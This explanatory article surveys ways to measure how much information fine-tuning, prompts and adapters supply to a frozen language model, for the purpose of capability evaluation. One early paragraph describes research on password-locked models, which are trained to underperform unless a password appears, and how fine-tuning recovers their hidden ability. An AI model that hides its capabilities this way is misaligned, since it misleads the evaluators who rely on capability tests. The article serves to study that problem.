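# Measuring how much information an elicitation intervention supplies to a frozen model

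## What it means to supply information to a frozen model

Capability elicitation means getting a finished language model to show abilities that it does not show when simply asked a question. Evaluators do this with better prompts, tools, or a short extra round of training, and the effect on test scores can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research that found the improvement comparable to multiplying a model's training compute by five to twenty. The institute says the aim is to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities. Unlocking an ability is different from adding to it, but both raise the score, so a higher score alone cannot be used to distinguish them.

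Suppose a model solves almost none of a set of chemistry problems. An evaluator then trains a small component on worked solutions, adding a few megabytes to the model's many gigabytes of original weights, and the model now solves most of the problems. The model may have already learned the chemistry from its original training data and lacked only something like the habit of working in steps before answering. In that case the ability was latent, meaning it was in the weights but did not show under ordinary prompting, and the evaluator elicited it. Alternatively, the chemistry may have come from the new component, in which case the evaluator taught the model something its weights did not contain. Most real cases are presumably a mixture.

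A model's score alone does not show whether training elicited an ability the model already had or created a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model can do equally poorly without examples whether an ability is latent or absent, and that its score can improve with more data in both cases. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that training on demonstrations and training on rewards can each elicit an existing ability or create a new one, although people often describe the first as imitation and the second as discovery. Demonstrations from a stronger model may teach the trained model behaviour it would never have produced, while a reward may only make a rare answer common.

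Researchers can be sure that a model has a hidden ability if they trained the model to hide it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, these models score badly even though they still have the stronger ability. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of that ability on tasks with long written answers, while a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred demonstrations. An ordinary model has no password to check against, so quick improvement from fine-tuning suggests a latent ability but doesn't prove one.

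The difference matters most for dangerous abilities. According to the lay summary of *Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, a model that has such an ability but has not been given the right prompt poses a very different risk from a model that lacks it. Donoway and colleagues explain that someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more resources, in a more predictable amount. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that some developers have been unable to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber abilities in their models.

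Developers and regulators already act on the results of elicitation. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The results contributed to the decision to release, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, commit to minimising under-elicitation, including by fine-tuning, and to at least matching the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. That last commitment is hard to apply without some idea of how much information those people would have to supply, because a malicious user who needs one sentence of instructions poses a different threat from one who needs ten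 thousand expert solutions.

### Where to draw the line

Greenblatt and colleagues informally define a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. The model possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. For translating single words from French into English, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Few people would dispute this, but the definition does not settle whether a prompt is still reasonable when it contains ten worked translations, a hundred, or several pages of vocabulary.

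Li and Liu distinguish elicitation from creation, their word for teaching, by what a model can practically reach. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Bare possibility would be too weak a test, since a language model gives almost any string of text some probability above zero. Training that makes behaviours inside this set more frequent is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. The classification therefore depends on the budget. An answer that appears once in a thousand attempts is accessible to an evaluator who draws ten thousand samples but not to one who draws ten.

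Another approach is to count. The dictionary seems like cheating because of how much it brings along, and one can try to measure that.

### The frozen model as a receiver

Suppose two parties have identical copies of a model's original weights, and one has found a way to make the model good at some task. To share the improved version, that party only has to send what is new, which the other combines with their own copy. The amount of information the intervention supplied is then measured by how long the message has to be. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) describes this in terms of communication theory. Fine-tuning is the encoder, the trained addition is a message of limited length, and the frozen model is the receiver. The model's weights are side information, which doesn't need to be sent because both ends already have it. The same message might do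 nothing for a different model, because its numbers act only in combination with one particular set of weights.

A rough calculation shows why the length is informative. Suppose a translation test covers 5,000 French words, and the model must choose the right English word for each from 1,024 candidates. Specifying each choice takes ten yes/no answers, or 10 bits, so a complete answer key takes 50,000 bits (ignoring the many French words that resemble their English counterparts). The prompt "Act as a professional French translator." has 40 characters, which is 320 bits as plain text, enough to specify the answers for 32 words. If the model then gets nearly all 5,000 right, almost all the information it needed was already in its weights.

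A short message is evidence of latent ability only if spelling out the ability from scratch would take a long message, as it does for the answer key. A cipher that shifts every letter three places along the alphabet can be described in one sentence, and a model that had never seen the cipher might learn it from that sentence.

Ordinary fine-tuning also fits this picture, even when it changes every weight in the model. Let $\Phi_0$ be the weights before training and $\Delta\Phi$ the change that training makes to them. The fine-tuned model is then $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, the notation Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) use in *LoRA*. For GPT-3, the model they had in mind, $\Delta\Phi$ is a list of 175 billion numbers, as long as the model itself. It is still a message to a frozen receiver, but a very wasteful one, which raises the question of whether a much smaller set of numbers could generate a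 difference that works as well.

### Interventions and training signals

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts what one can send into three groups, and treats everything in them as programs that can use the model's weights. The first group leaves the weights alone and controls how the model runs. It includes written prompts, and a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations, can be placed there too. The second group supplies new parameters, such as an adapter or the full difference $\Delta\Phi$. A soft prompt, which is a sequence of trained vectors used in place of a prompt's words, has features of both groups. In the third group, the message is a training set, and the program that receives it does the fine-tuning itself.

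LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the most popular kind of adapter. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen, and the model computes with $W_0 + BA$ instead, where $B$ is a tall thin matrix and $A$ a short wide one. Their shared inner dimension $r$ is the rank. If $W_0$ has $d_{\text{in}}$ columns and $d_{\text{out}}$ rows, the adapter has $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ trained parameters. A square matrix of side 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, and a rank-4 adapter for it has 32,768. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the frozen model. With rank 4 on two of the matrices in each layer, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

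An adapter needs a signal to train on. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the signal is a set of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. Training raises the probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common RL algorithm called GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so a group of answers with identical scores provides no training signal.

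### Bits and codelength

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model gives an outcome the probability $p$, the codelength of that outcome under the model is

$$-\log_2 p \ \text{ bits.}$$

A label with probability 1/4 has a codelength of 2 bits, the number of yes/no questions needed to pick out one of four equally likely options. A label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015. The codelength of a text is the sum of the codelengths of its tokens, each predicted from the ones before it.

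Arithmetic coding turns these predictions into a real file: it starts from the interval between 0 and 1, narrows it at every token to a slice whose share of the interval equals that token's probability, and stores a binary fraction that lies inside the last slice. Likely texts end in wide slices, and it takes few digits to name a point in a wide slice. Anyone with the same model can run the predictions again and read the text back. The overhead is tiny. And as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, stress, the loss that developers minimise when they train a language model is this same codelength, so training for better prediction is training for better compression. (Many papers report it in nats, which use the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

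Codelength measures learning in bits. If the frozen model assigns the right label a probability of 1/4 and the fine-tuned model assigns it 1/2, the label takes one bit less to encode. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure, excess description length, to account for whether this saving carries over to labels outside the training set.

### Four quantities in one adapter

The question "How many bits did the intervention supply?" still has at least four answers, which a hypothetical example can help distinguish. Suppose an evaluator adds a rank-4 LoRA adapter to 64 matrices, each 4,096 × 4,096, so the adapter has about 2.1 million parameters. The evaluator trains it by RL on 1,000 maths problems, sampling eight answers to each and marking every answer right or wrong. The model's score on new problems rises from 30% to 70%.

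The easiest figure to get is the adapter's stored size, which is the number of parameters times the precision of each. At 16 bits per parameter, this is 33.6 million bits, or 4.2 megabytes. The figure depends partly on the file format, since saving the same numbers at 32 bits doubles the size without changing the model's behaviour. David and colleagues argue more generally that parameter count, rank and precision measure storage, which is not necessarily the information that matters for behaviour.

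Another quantity is the adapter's capacity, the most information it could hold. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) defines capacity as the number of bits an adapter retains when trained to memorise random data, which contains no pattern to exploit. If such a test gave 2 bits per parameter for the invented adapter, its capacity would be 4.2 million bits. The maths training may have used very little of that capacity.

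The signal that trained the adapter was much smaller. It consisted of 8,000 right-or-wrong marks, each carrying at most one bit, for a maximum of 8,000 bits. The actual total is a little lower, because a mark carries a full bit only when right and wrong are equally likely. At a 30% success rate, it carries 0.88 bits. If the evaluator had instead used 1,000 written solutions of 300 tokens each, at an average of one bit per token, the signal would have been 300,000 bits, much of it about phrasing that is irrelevant to the mathematics. Both counts exclude the text of the problems, on the assumption that the sender and receiver already have it. Any figure in bits depends on what the two are assumed to share.

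The last quantity is the length of the shortest description that still produces the gain. Suppose a 60-character instruction takes the frozen model to the same 70% without an adapter. At 8 bits per character, that instruction is 480 bits long, so the shortest description is at most 480 bits. We can only establish an upper bound, because there may be a shorter description that no one has found.

For a single gain, then, the largest of the four figures is about 70,000 times the smallest. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* starts from a similar gap, and calls it wasteful to use a terabit of weights to represent what a model learned from a gigabit or a megabit of data. The four figures do constrain one another to some extent. An adapter cannot hold more bits than its file contains, and because the file is itself one description of the gain, the shortest description cannot be longer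 than the file plus the few lines of code that load it. We therefore learn very little from a large file about how much the intervention supplied, but a very small file puts a tight limit on it. This is why Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) attracted attention when, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, they raised a model's maths score by training just 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all. The adapter's size does not limit the signal, so a training set can carry far more bits than the adapter has room for, in which case some of them go unlearned.

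## Fine-tuning inside very small subspaces of the weights

An intervention with fewer parameters sends fewer bits to the frozen model, so one obvious experiment is to keep shrinking the trained part and see when the gain disappears. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) developed a way to do this for networks trained from scratch. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained language models. Measuring elicitation by counting trained parameters goes back to these two papers, whose findings also motivated LoRA.

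### Training along random directions

A network with $D$ weights is a point in a space of $D$ dimensions, and ordinary training can move that point in any direction. Li and colleagues let it move only along a few directions that they draw at random:

1. They fix the starting weights $\theta_0$. For a new network, these are random numbers.
2. They draw a random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and never change it afterwards. Each column is a direction in weight space.
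3. They set the network's weights to $\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$, where $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers that starts at zero, and train only $z$, by gradient descent.
4. They compare the result with a network in which training could change all $D$ weights. If it falls short of 90% of that network's performance, they start again with a larger $d$.

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches the 90% mark. Training still changes nearly every weight, since each coordinate of $z$ slightly changes all of them, but it can change them in only $d$ independent ways.

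Li and colleagues use a toy problem to explain the surprising fact that random directions work at all. The problem divides 1,000 numbers into ten blocks of 100. The numbers in the first block must sum to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Because there are only ten constraints, one can move from any solution in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. If training may use ten random directions, the constraints become ten equations in ten unknowns, which almost always have a solution. With nine directions there are only nine unknowns, and the ten equations almost never have a solution. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, the number of constraints that training has to satisfy.

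The solutions of a real network do not form a flat sheet like this. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) define intrinsic dimension for a solution set of any shape as the smallest $d$ at which a random $d$-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one. Strictly applied, this definition gives the full $D$ for any solution set of finite extent, because a random plane with fewer dimensions always has some chance of missing it. The 90% threshold enlarges the target by admitting near-solutions. Li and colleagues also used it because the dimension needed to match full performance exactly varied widely, and came close to $D$ when the network they were trying to match was very well tuned.

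The answer also depends on where training starts. Suppose the good settings of the weights fill a ball of radius $r$, whose centre is at distance $R$ from $\theta_0$. A random $d$-dimensional plane through $\theta_0$ passes the centre at an average squared distance of $R^2(1 - d/D)$, so it typically reaches the ball once

$$d \approx D\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right).$$

Training needs three quarters of all $D$ dimensions if the radius is half the distance, and none if $\theta_0$ is already inside the ball. Since measured dimensions are often below 1% of $D$, the region of good weights can't look much like a small ball. It must stretch very far in nearly every direction and be narrow in only a few. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that commonly find this shape in trained networks, with a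 few stiff directions and many nearly flat ones. For a loss with constant curvature, the paper derives a formula in which the required dimension depends on the curvature, the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and how that displacement is oriented relative to the stiff directions.

### What Li and colleagues measured

The tasks ranged from balancing a pole to classifying photographs. All the networks started from random weights.

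| Task | Type of network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Simulated walking humanoid | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| The video game Pong, from pixels | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
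| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| MNIST with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

The fully connected digit classifier has an intrinsic dimension of 750, meaning it needs 750 coordinates, or 0.4% of its weights. Making such a network bigger hardly changes the number of coordinates it needs, because the extra weights only add directions in which the weights don't need to change. Across 20 fully connected networks for the same digits, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, while the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of 1.33, some of which may be noise.

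The type of network matters much more. A convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, needs 290 coordinates for the digits. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the convolutional network's intrinsic dimension rose to 1,400, while the fully connected network's stayed at 750. Intrinsic dimension therefore describes a task and a network together.

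Li and colleagues connected the method to description length. Storing the fully connected classifier takes a random seed that regenerates $\theta_0$, another seed that regenerates $P$, and the 750 trained numbers. At 32 bits each, the numbers take about 3 kilobytes, compared with nearly 800 for the whole network. This gives an upper bound on the length of the solution's shortest description. By the principle of minimum description length (MDL), the better of two equally accurate models is the one with the shorter description, which here is the convolutional network, as expected. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they count degrees of freedom rather than bits, and add that the two differ only by a constant factor if every number has the same precision.

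### Starting from a pretrained model

Aghajanyan and colleagues used the same equation but set the starting point $\theta_0$ to the weights of a pretrained language model. Setting $z = 0$ therefore gives the frozen model, and $z$ specifies the entire change from it to the fine-tuned model.

Language models are large enough to make $P$ a problem. For RoBERTa-Large, one of the models they tested, a matrix with 1,000 columns would take up 1.42 terabytes. They used the Fastfood transform instead, which computes $Pz$ by a short chain of structured random operations and never writes the matrix out. They also introduced a structure-aware variant. The original method treats the weights as one long list, although the layers of a language model specialise in different things. The variant gives each layer $i$ a trained scale $\lambda_i$:

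$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i (Pz)_i.$$

Training can then make larger changes in the layers that matter for the task. To keep the comparison fair, the total number of trained parameters stays at $d$, so for a model with $m$ layers, $z$ has $m$ fewer coordinates to make room for the scales.

MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. RoBERTa-Large reached the 90% mark on it with 207 trained numbers using layer scales, and 322 without them. On QQP, a similar task with pairs of questions and about 363,000 examples, it needed 774 with or without the layer scales. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP, even with the layer scales. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that about 200 numbers fit in less than a kilobyte. Morris and colleagues also often achieved that size, but only with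 RL on large models. The figure of 207 is an upper bound because random directions are a crude way to search, and Aghajanyan and colleagues think the true dimension is probably much lower.

They then retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks after every 10,000 training updates, up to 200,000. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, although the model was only learning to fill in missing words and never saw the data for the six tasks. Easier tasks had lower dimensions throughout. For example, judging whether a restaurant review is positive took fewer coordinates than solving inference problems that people had written to fool language models.

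Larger pretrained models also had lower intrinsic dimensions on MRPC. This evidence is weaker, because Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources to train a series of models that differed only in size, and instead compared existing models from eight families with different training methods. Still, in the earlier result on handwritten digits, making an untrained network 24 times bigger barely changed its intrinsic dimension. The tasks and architectures are too different for a strict comparison, but size alone does not seem to lower the dimension, so the reduction presumably comes from what pretraining stores in the additional weights.

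Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret $d$ as the minimal description length of a task "within the framework dictated by the pre-trained representations". This is very close to the idea of a message to a frozen receiver, with the message's length measured in parameters.

### A few weights, a few examples

*Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to LoRA that trains a random selection of the model's own weights, without a projection matrix. This is equivalent to using a $P$ in the equation above whose columns each contain a single 1 and are otherwise zero.

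*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports much smaller parameter counts than Aghajanyan and colleagues did. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered across task formats, subject areas, model families and model sizes. The paper treats its parameter counts as upper bounds on what elicitation needs, and suggests that the relationship might help distinguish elicitation from teaching. To use it that way, one would want to see the curve for an ability the model is known to lack.

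Recovering a share of the gap between the frozen and fine-tuned scores is a different target from reaching a share of the fine-tuned score. Suppose a frozen model guesses on a two-way test and gets 50%, and full fine-tuning takes it to 85%. Li and colleagues' 90% mark is then 76.5%, which recovers only about three quarters of the gap. Recovering 95% of the gap means scoring 83.25%. Measuring the gap is fairer because it gives no credit for what the frozen model already does. But some of the gap may have little to do with ability. If a model loses half its marks by writing answers in a form that the grader rejects, training ten parameters might well recover that half.

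Reasoning is a harder case than paraphrase. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, describes fine-tuning three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct on reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Training on as few as 29 traces recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved only slightly or got worse at reasoning, even though they got better at predicting the text of unseen traces. A rank-1 LoRA adapter also produced a large improvement in the 32-billion-parameter model, so its advantage does not come simply from having more weights to train.

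In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained an adapter of this kind on 1,000 R1 traces. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the frozen model scored 23%, the model with the adapter 50%, and a full fine-tune 60%. On graduate-level science questions, the three scores were 49%, 58.1% and 59.1%. Across three benchmarks, the adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the full fine-tune's gain.

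The workshop paper concludes that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. This is plausible, but a larger model might also be better at learning something new from 29 examples, and the results do not distinguish between the two explanations. The interventions are also larger than they sound. The adapter has nearly 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but that is still several million parameters, which would take up more than ten megabytes at 16 bits each. The 1,000 traces in the study by Ward and colleagues contain about 10 million tokens. If the 29 traces are of similar length, they total about 290,000 tokens, roughly the length of two or three novels.

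### Easy tasks have low dimensions too

Producing an ability by training only 200 numbers does not show that the model already had it. The pole-balancing network started from random weights, so it had no latent ability to elicit, and it needed only four trained numbers because the task is easy. The digit classifiers also started from random weights, and 290 coordinates is not far from the 207 that RoBERTa-Large needed for paraphrases.

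To judge how much pretraining contributed, we need to know how many coordinates the same architecture would take to reach the same score from random starting weights. Pretraining contributed very little if the answer is 300, and nearly everything if it is 300,000. Aghajanyan and colleagues do not give a figure for random weights. Their measurements on pretraining checkpoints come closest, since a dimension that falls during pretraining is good evidence that pretraining supplies something the task needs.

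The comparison has to use the same target score for both networks, whereas the usual 90% rule sets the target at 90% of what each network reaches with full training. Suppose two thirds of the pairs in a paraphrase test are paraphrases, and full training from random weights only reaches 70%. The target for that network is then 63%, which it could exceed by answering "yes" every time. The untrained network's intrinsic dimension would be close to zero, and it would look better prepared for the task than RoBERTa. It might never reach a fixed target such as 81%, because a few thousand sentence pairs are not enough to learn English from.

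A large saving compared with random weights shows that pretraining supplied most of what the task requires, but the model may have had only the component skills and not the ability itself. A model pretrained without any examples of the letter-shifting cipher could probably learn it with few coordinates, because it already has the alphabet and can count, whereas a network with random weights would have to learn those as well. The saving would be large, yet it would be natural to say that fine-tuning taught the model the cipher. A better baseline would be a second model with the same general pretraining but without any text on the ability in question, though hardly anyone outside the developers could afford to train one.

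The measured dimension also depends on how the training answers are written. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 4B on one set of grade-school maths problems with 14 styles of solution. They varied the size of a LoRA adapter, instead of using random projections, to find the smallest that reached a common training accuracy. Solutions written as short programs required 1.49 million parameters, while bare answers required 5,246 million, about 3,500 times as many. The larger figure exceeds the model's own parameter count because a full-rank adapter stores two large matrices for each one it changes. Brief explanations required 3.92 million parameters, but adding two irrelevant steps to each raised this to 533 million.

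The frozen model was the same in every case. An evaluator who had tried only bare answers would have wrongly concluded that the model needed billions of new parameters to do grade-school maths. A high dimension may just mean that the training data was unsuitable or that gradient descent missed an existing solution. A low dimension is more informative, since someone has produced the gain with that many numbers. But the count leaves out whatever information the worked solutions supplied.

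### Why a parameter count is not a bit count

The parameters counted so far are real numbers, and a real number can carry any amount of information if it has enough digits. One could store the 50,000-bit answer key to the French translation test in a single parameter by writing it as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. No ordinary network could decode the key from that number, but counting parameters does not rule it out. The count limits information only once the precision is fixed. For $d$ coordinates of $b$ bits each, the limit is $d \times b$ bits, plus the bits needed for a seed.

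For 200 coordinates, about as many as RoBERTa-Large needed on MRPC, the totals are:

| Bits per coordinate | Length of the message | File size |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6,400 bits | 800 bytes |
| 16 | 3,200 bits | 400 bytes |
| 4 | 800 bits | 100 bytes |

The training set for that task has about 3,700 yes-or-no labels, which contain at most 3,700 bits. At 32 bits per coordinate, 200 coordinates hold 6,400 bits, enough to store every label, so only the score on unseen pairs rules out the possibility that fine-tuning merely stored the answers. At 4 bits per coordinate, the total is 800 bits, enough for less than a quarter of the labels, and the small size is itself evidence against memorization. Claiming the 800-bit figure, however, requires rounding each coordinate to one of 16 values and checking that the model still passes the 90% mark.

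Using the fewest coordinates $d$ does not always give the shortest message. Suppose 200 coordinates work only at 16 bits each, while 400 work at 4 bits each. The first message takes 3,200 bits and the second takes 1,600, but a search for the lowest $d$ would select the first.

The same problem turns up in the theory. Aghajanyan and colleagues bound how much higher the error of a model trained in a subspace can be on new examples than on its $m$ training examples. The bound grows with $\sqrt{d/m}$ in the body of the paper and with $\sqrt{d \log r / m}$ in the appendix, where $r$ is the number of values that a coordinate can take. The term $d \log r$ is the length of the message, and the simpler formula treats $\log r$ as a constant. With 207 coordinates and 3,700 examples, and ignoring a constant factor, $\sqrt{d/m}$ is 0.24. Including $\log r$ at 32 bits per coordinate raises this to 1.11,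 which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. At 4 bits it is 0.39.

The matrix $P$, by contrast, takes very few bits to send, although it may be thousands of times larger than the model. Sender and receiver can both generate it from a seed of 32 or 64 bits if they have agreed on the method. This requires $P$ to be independent of the task. If an evaluator tries 1,024 seeds and keeps the best, the choice can carry 10 bits, and picking the best of four learning rates can add 2 more. These 12 bits are negligible beside 3,200 bits, but not beside the 40 bits in ten parameters at 4 bits each. A random selection of weights also needs only the seed, but naming 100 hand-picked weights out of a billion takes about 2,465 bits, more than the 1,600 bits needed for their new values at 16 bits each.

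These considerations are among the reasons to count in bits. Donoway and colleagues say the relationship between parameter count and effective complexity in fine-tuning is unclear, and *Bits That Count* measures elicitation by the generalisable information a model learns.

An experiment with random labels illustrates how much the storage size of the coordinates can exceed the information they hold. Li and colleagues trained a network to memorise random digits for 50,000 images, and it needed 190,000 coordinates to get 90% of them right. A random digit contains $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, so the labels contain about 166,000 bits in total. The coordinates take up 6.1 million bits at 32 bits each, but on average each stored less than one bit of information about the labels.

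## Matched parameter budgets and the bits an adapter can hold

A small trained component can solve an easy task even if the frozen model has no latent ability to do it, so an evaluator needs a baseline to compare any gain with. One option is to fix the number of trainable parameters and vary the base model, the matrices the adapter modifies, or the task. For example, an adapter large enough to store the answers should also do well on a meaningless task of the same form, where the frozen model's abilities can't help performance.

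Measurements of memorisation show that adapters with the same parameter count can differ more than tenfold in how much information they can hold. Comparisons with matched parameter budgets nevertheless rely on the assumption that adapters of equal size have equal capacity.

### Control tasks

The meaningless-task comparison comes from research on probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a frozen language model, for example to label each word's part of speech. If the probe labels words accurately, the activations may encode parts of speech, or the probe may just have learned the labels from its own training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on a second task that the frozen model cannot have learned anything about.

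Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag from the same list of 45 parts of speech and kept it fixed, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. A probe can do well only by recognising each word from its activations and remembering its tag, which takes up to $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits, per word. Because words recur with the same tags, one can still score the probe on new sentences. That would be impossible if every occurrence had its own random tag, as each image had its own random label in Li and colleagues' memorisation experiment. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

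On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, they found:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The scores on the real tags are almost identical, but the score on random tags shows that the probe with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its real-tag score by memorising words, though not that it did. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, left its selectivity about the same.

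Control tasks can also reveal an effect of training that comparing a trained network with an untrained one misses. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer labelled 96.6% of words correctly, and one on an untrained network with the same word vectors labelled almost as many, 96.3%. On random tags, however, the probe on the untrained network reached about 76%, against 65% for the probe on ELMo. Individual words are harder to pick out from ELMo's activations, so the ELMo probe must have relied more on something else, presumably the grammar that ELMo had learned.

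Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained a "shift adapter", which adds one vector to each layer's activations, the same for every input. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trained parameters and a rank-8 LoRA has 9.2 million. Averaged over 17 tasks and 18 models, the frozen models scored 62.0%, the shift adapters 74.6% and the LoRAs 74.5%. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the expertise. Since the added vectors are the same for every question, any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the frozen model's own computation.

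Gröger and colleagues also trained shift adapters on two arbitrary rules that no model could have learned in pretraining, a cipher that replaces a word's first letter and a lookup table of words. The adapters followed these rules on 83% of held-out prompts, close to the 87% they reached on simple transformations that the models could already do, such as copying the input. They acknowledge that in this case the table comes from training and the base model contributes only the ability to use it. A fixed vector can evidently hold a table of answers, so success on a task with only 40,000 trained parameters does not show that the ability was latent in the model.

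They propose testing whether the gain extends to inputs outside the training set. This test distinguishes learning a rule from storing individual items, but a rule can also be new to the model, as with the letter-shifting cipher. Even a complete substitution key for 26 letters takes only about 88 bits, and a model that has learned the key can apply it to words it never saw in training.

### The same adapter on another base model

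Holding the adapter fixed and changing the base model is a more direct way to find out what pretraining contributed. Gröger and colleagues did this with 15 published checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-7B. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a shift adapter raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until pretraining reached 105 billion tokens. The parameter budget was the same at every checkpoint, so the later gain on science questions depends on something the model learned between 9 and 105 billion tokens.

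After the model had trained on 9 billion tokens, a rank-8 LoRA could get it to write in 40 to 42 of the 42 non-Latin writing systems tested, and a shift adapter in only 7 or 8. At 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter managed 38 to 41, while the LoRA's score hardly changed. A natural interpretation is that the LoRA taught the early model most of these scripts, while a much smaller intervention could elicit them from the later one. An evaluator who used only the LoRA would have missed this difference.

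*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) reports a more extreme comparison, between a pretrained RoBERTa-base and a copy with random weights. At the same LoRA rank, the pretrained model does much better. RoBERTa-large with a rank-2 adapter also beats RoBERTa-base with a rank-6 adapter on most of eight tasks. The larger model has twice as many layers, each a third wider, so the rank-6 adapter has about 12% more parameters than the rank-2 one if both modify the same kinds of matrices.

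On easy tasks, an adapter may not need the base model. Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, trained LoRA adapters on networks whose other weights were random and frozen. Rank-8 adapters classified about 96% of handwritten digits correctly, and they did equally well when the frozen weights were all zero. With the frozen weights at zero, the product $BA$ is the entire weight matrix, so the adapter is the whole network and there is nothing to elicit. On photographs of flowers, however, replacing a pretrained vision model's weights with random ones lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In language modelling, a random network with 900 million weights and rank-8 adapters had a final loss 0.79 nats per token (1.14 bits) higher than that of a fully trained network of the same size.

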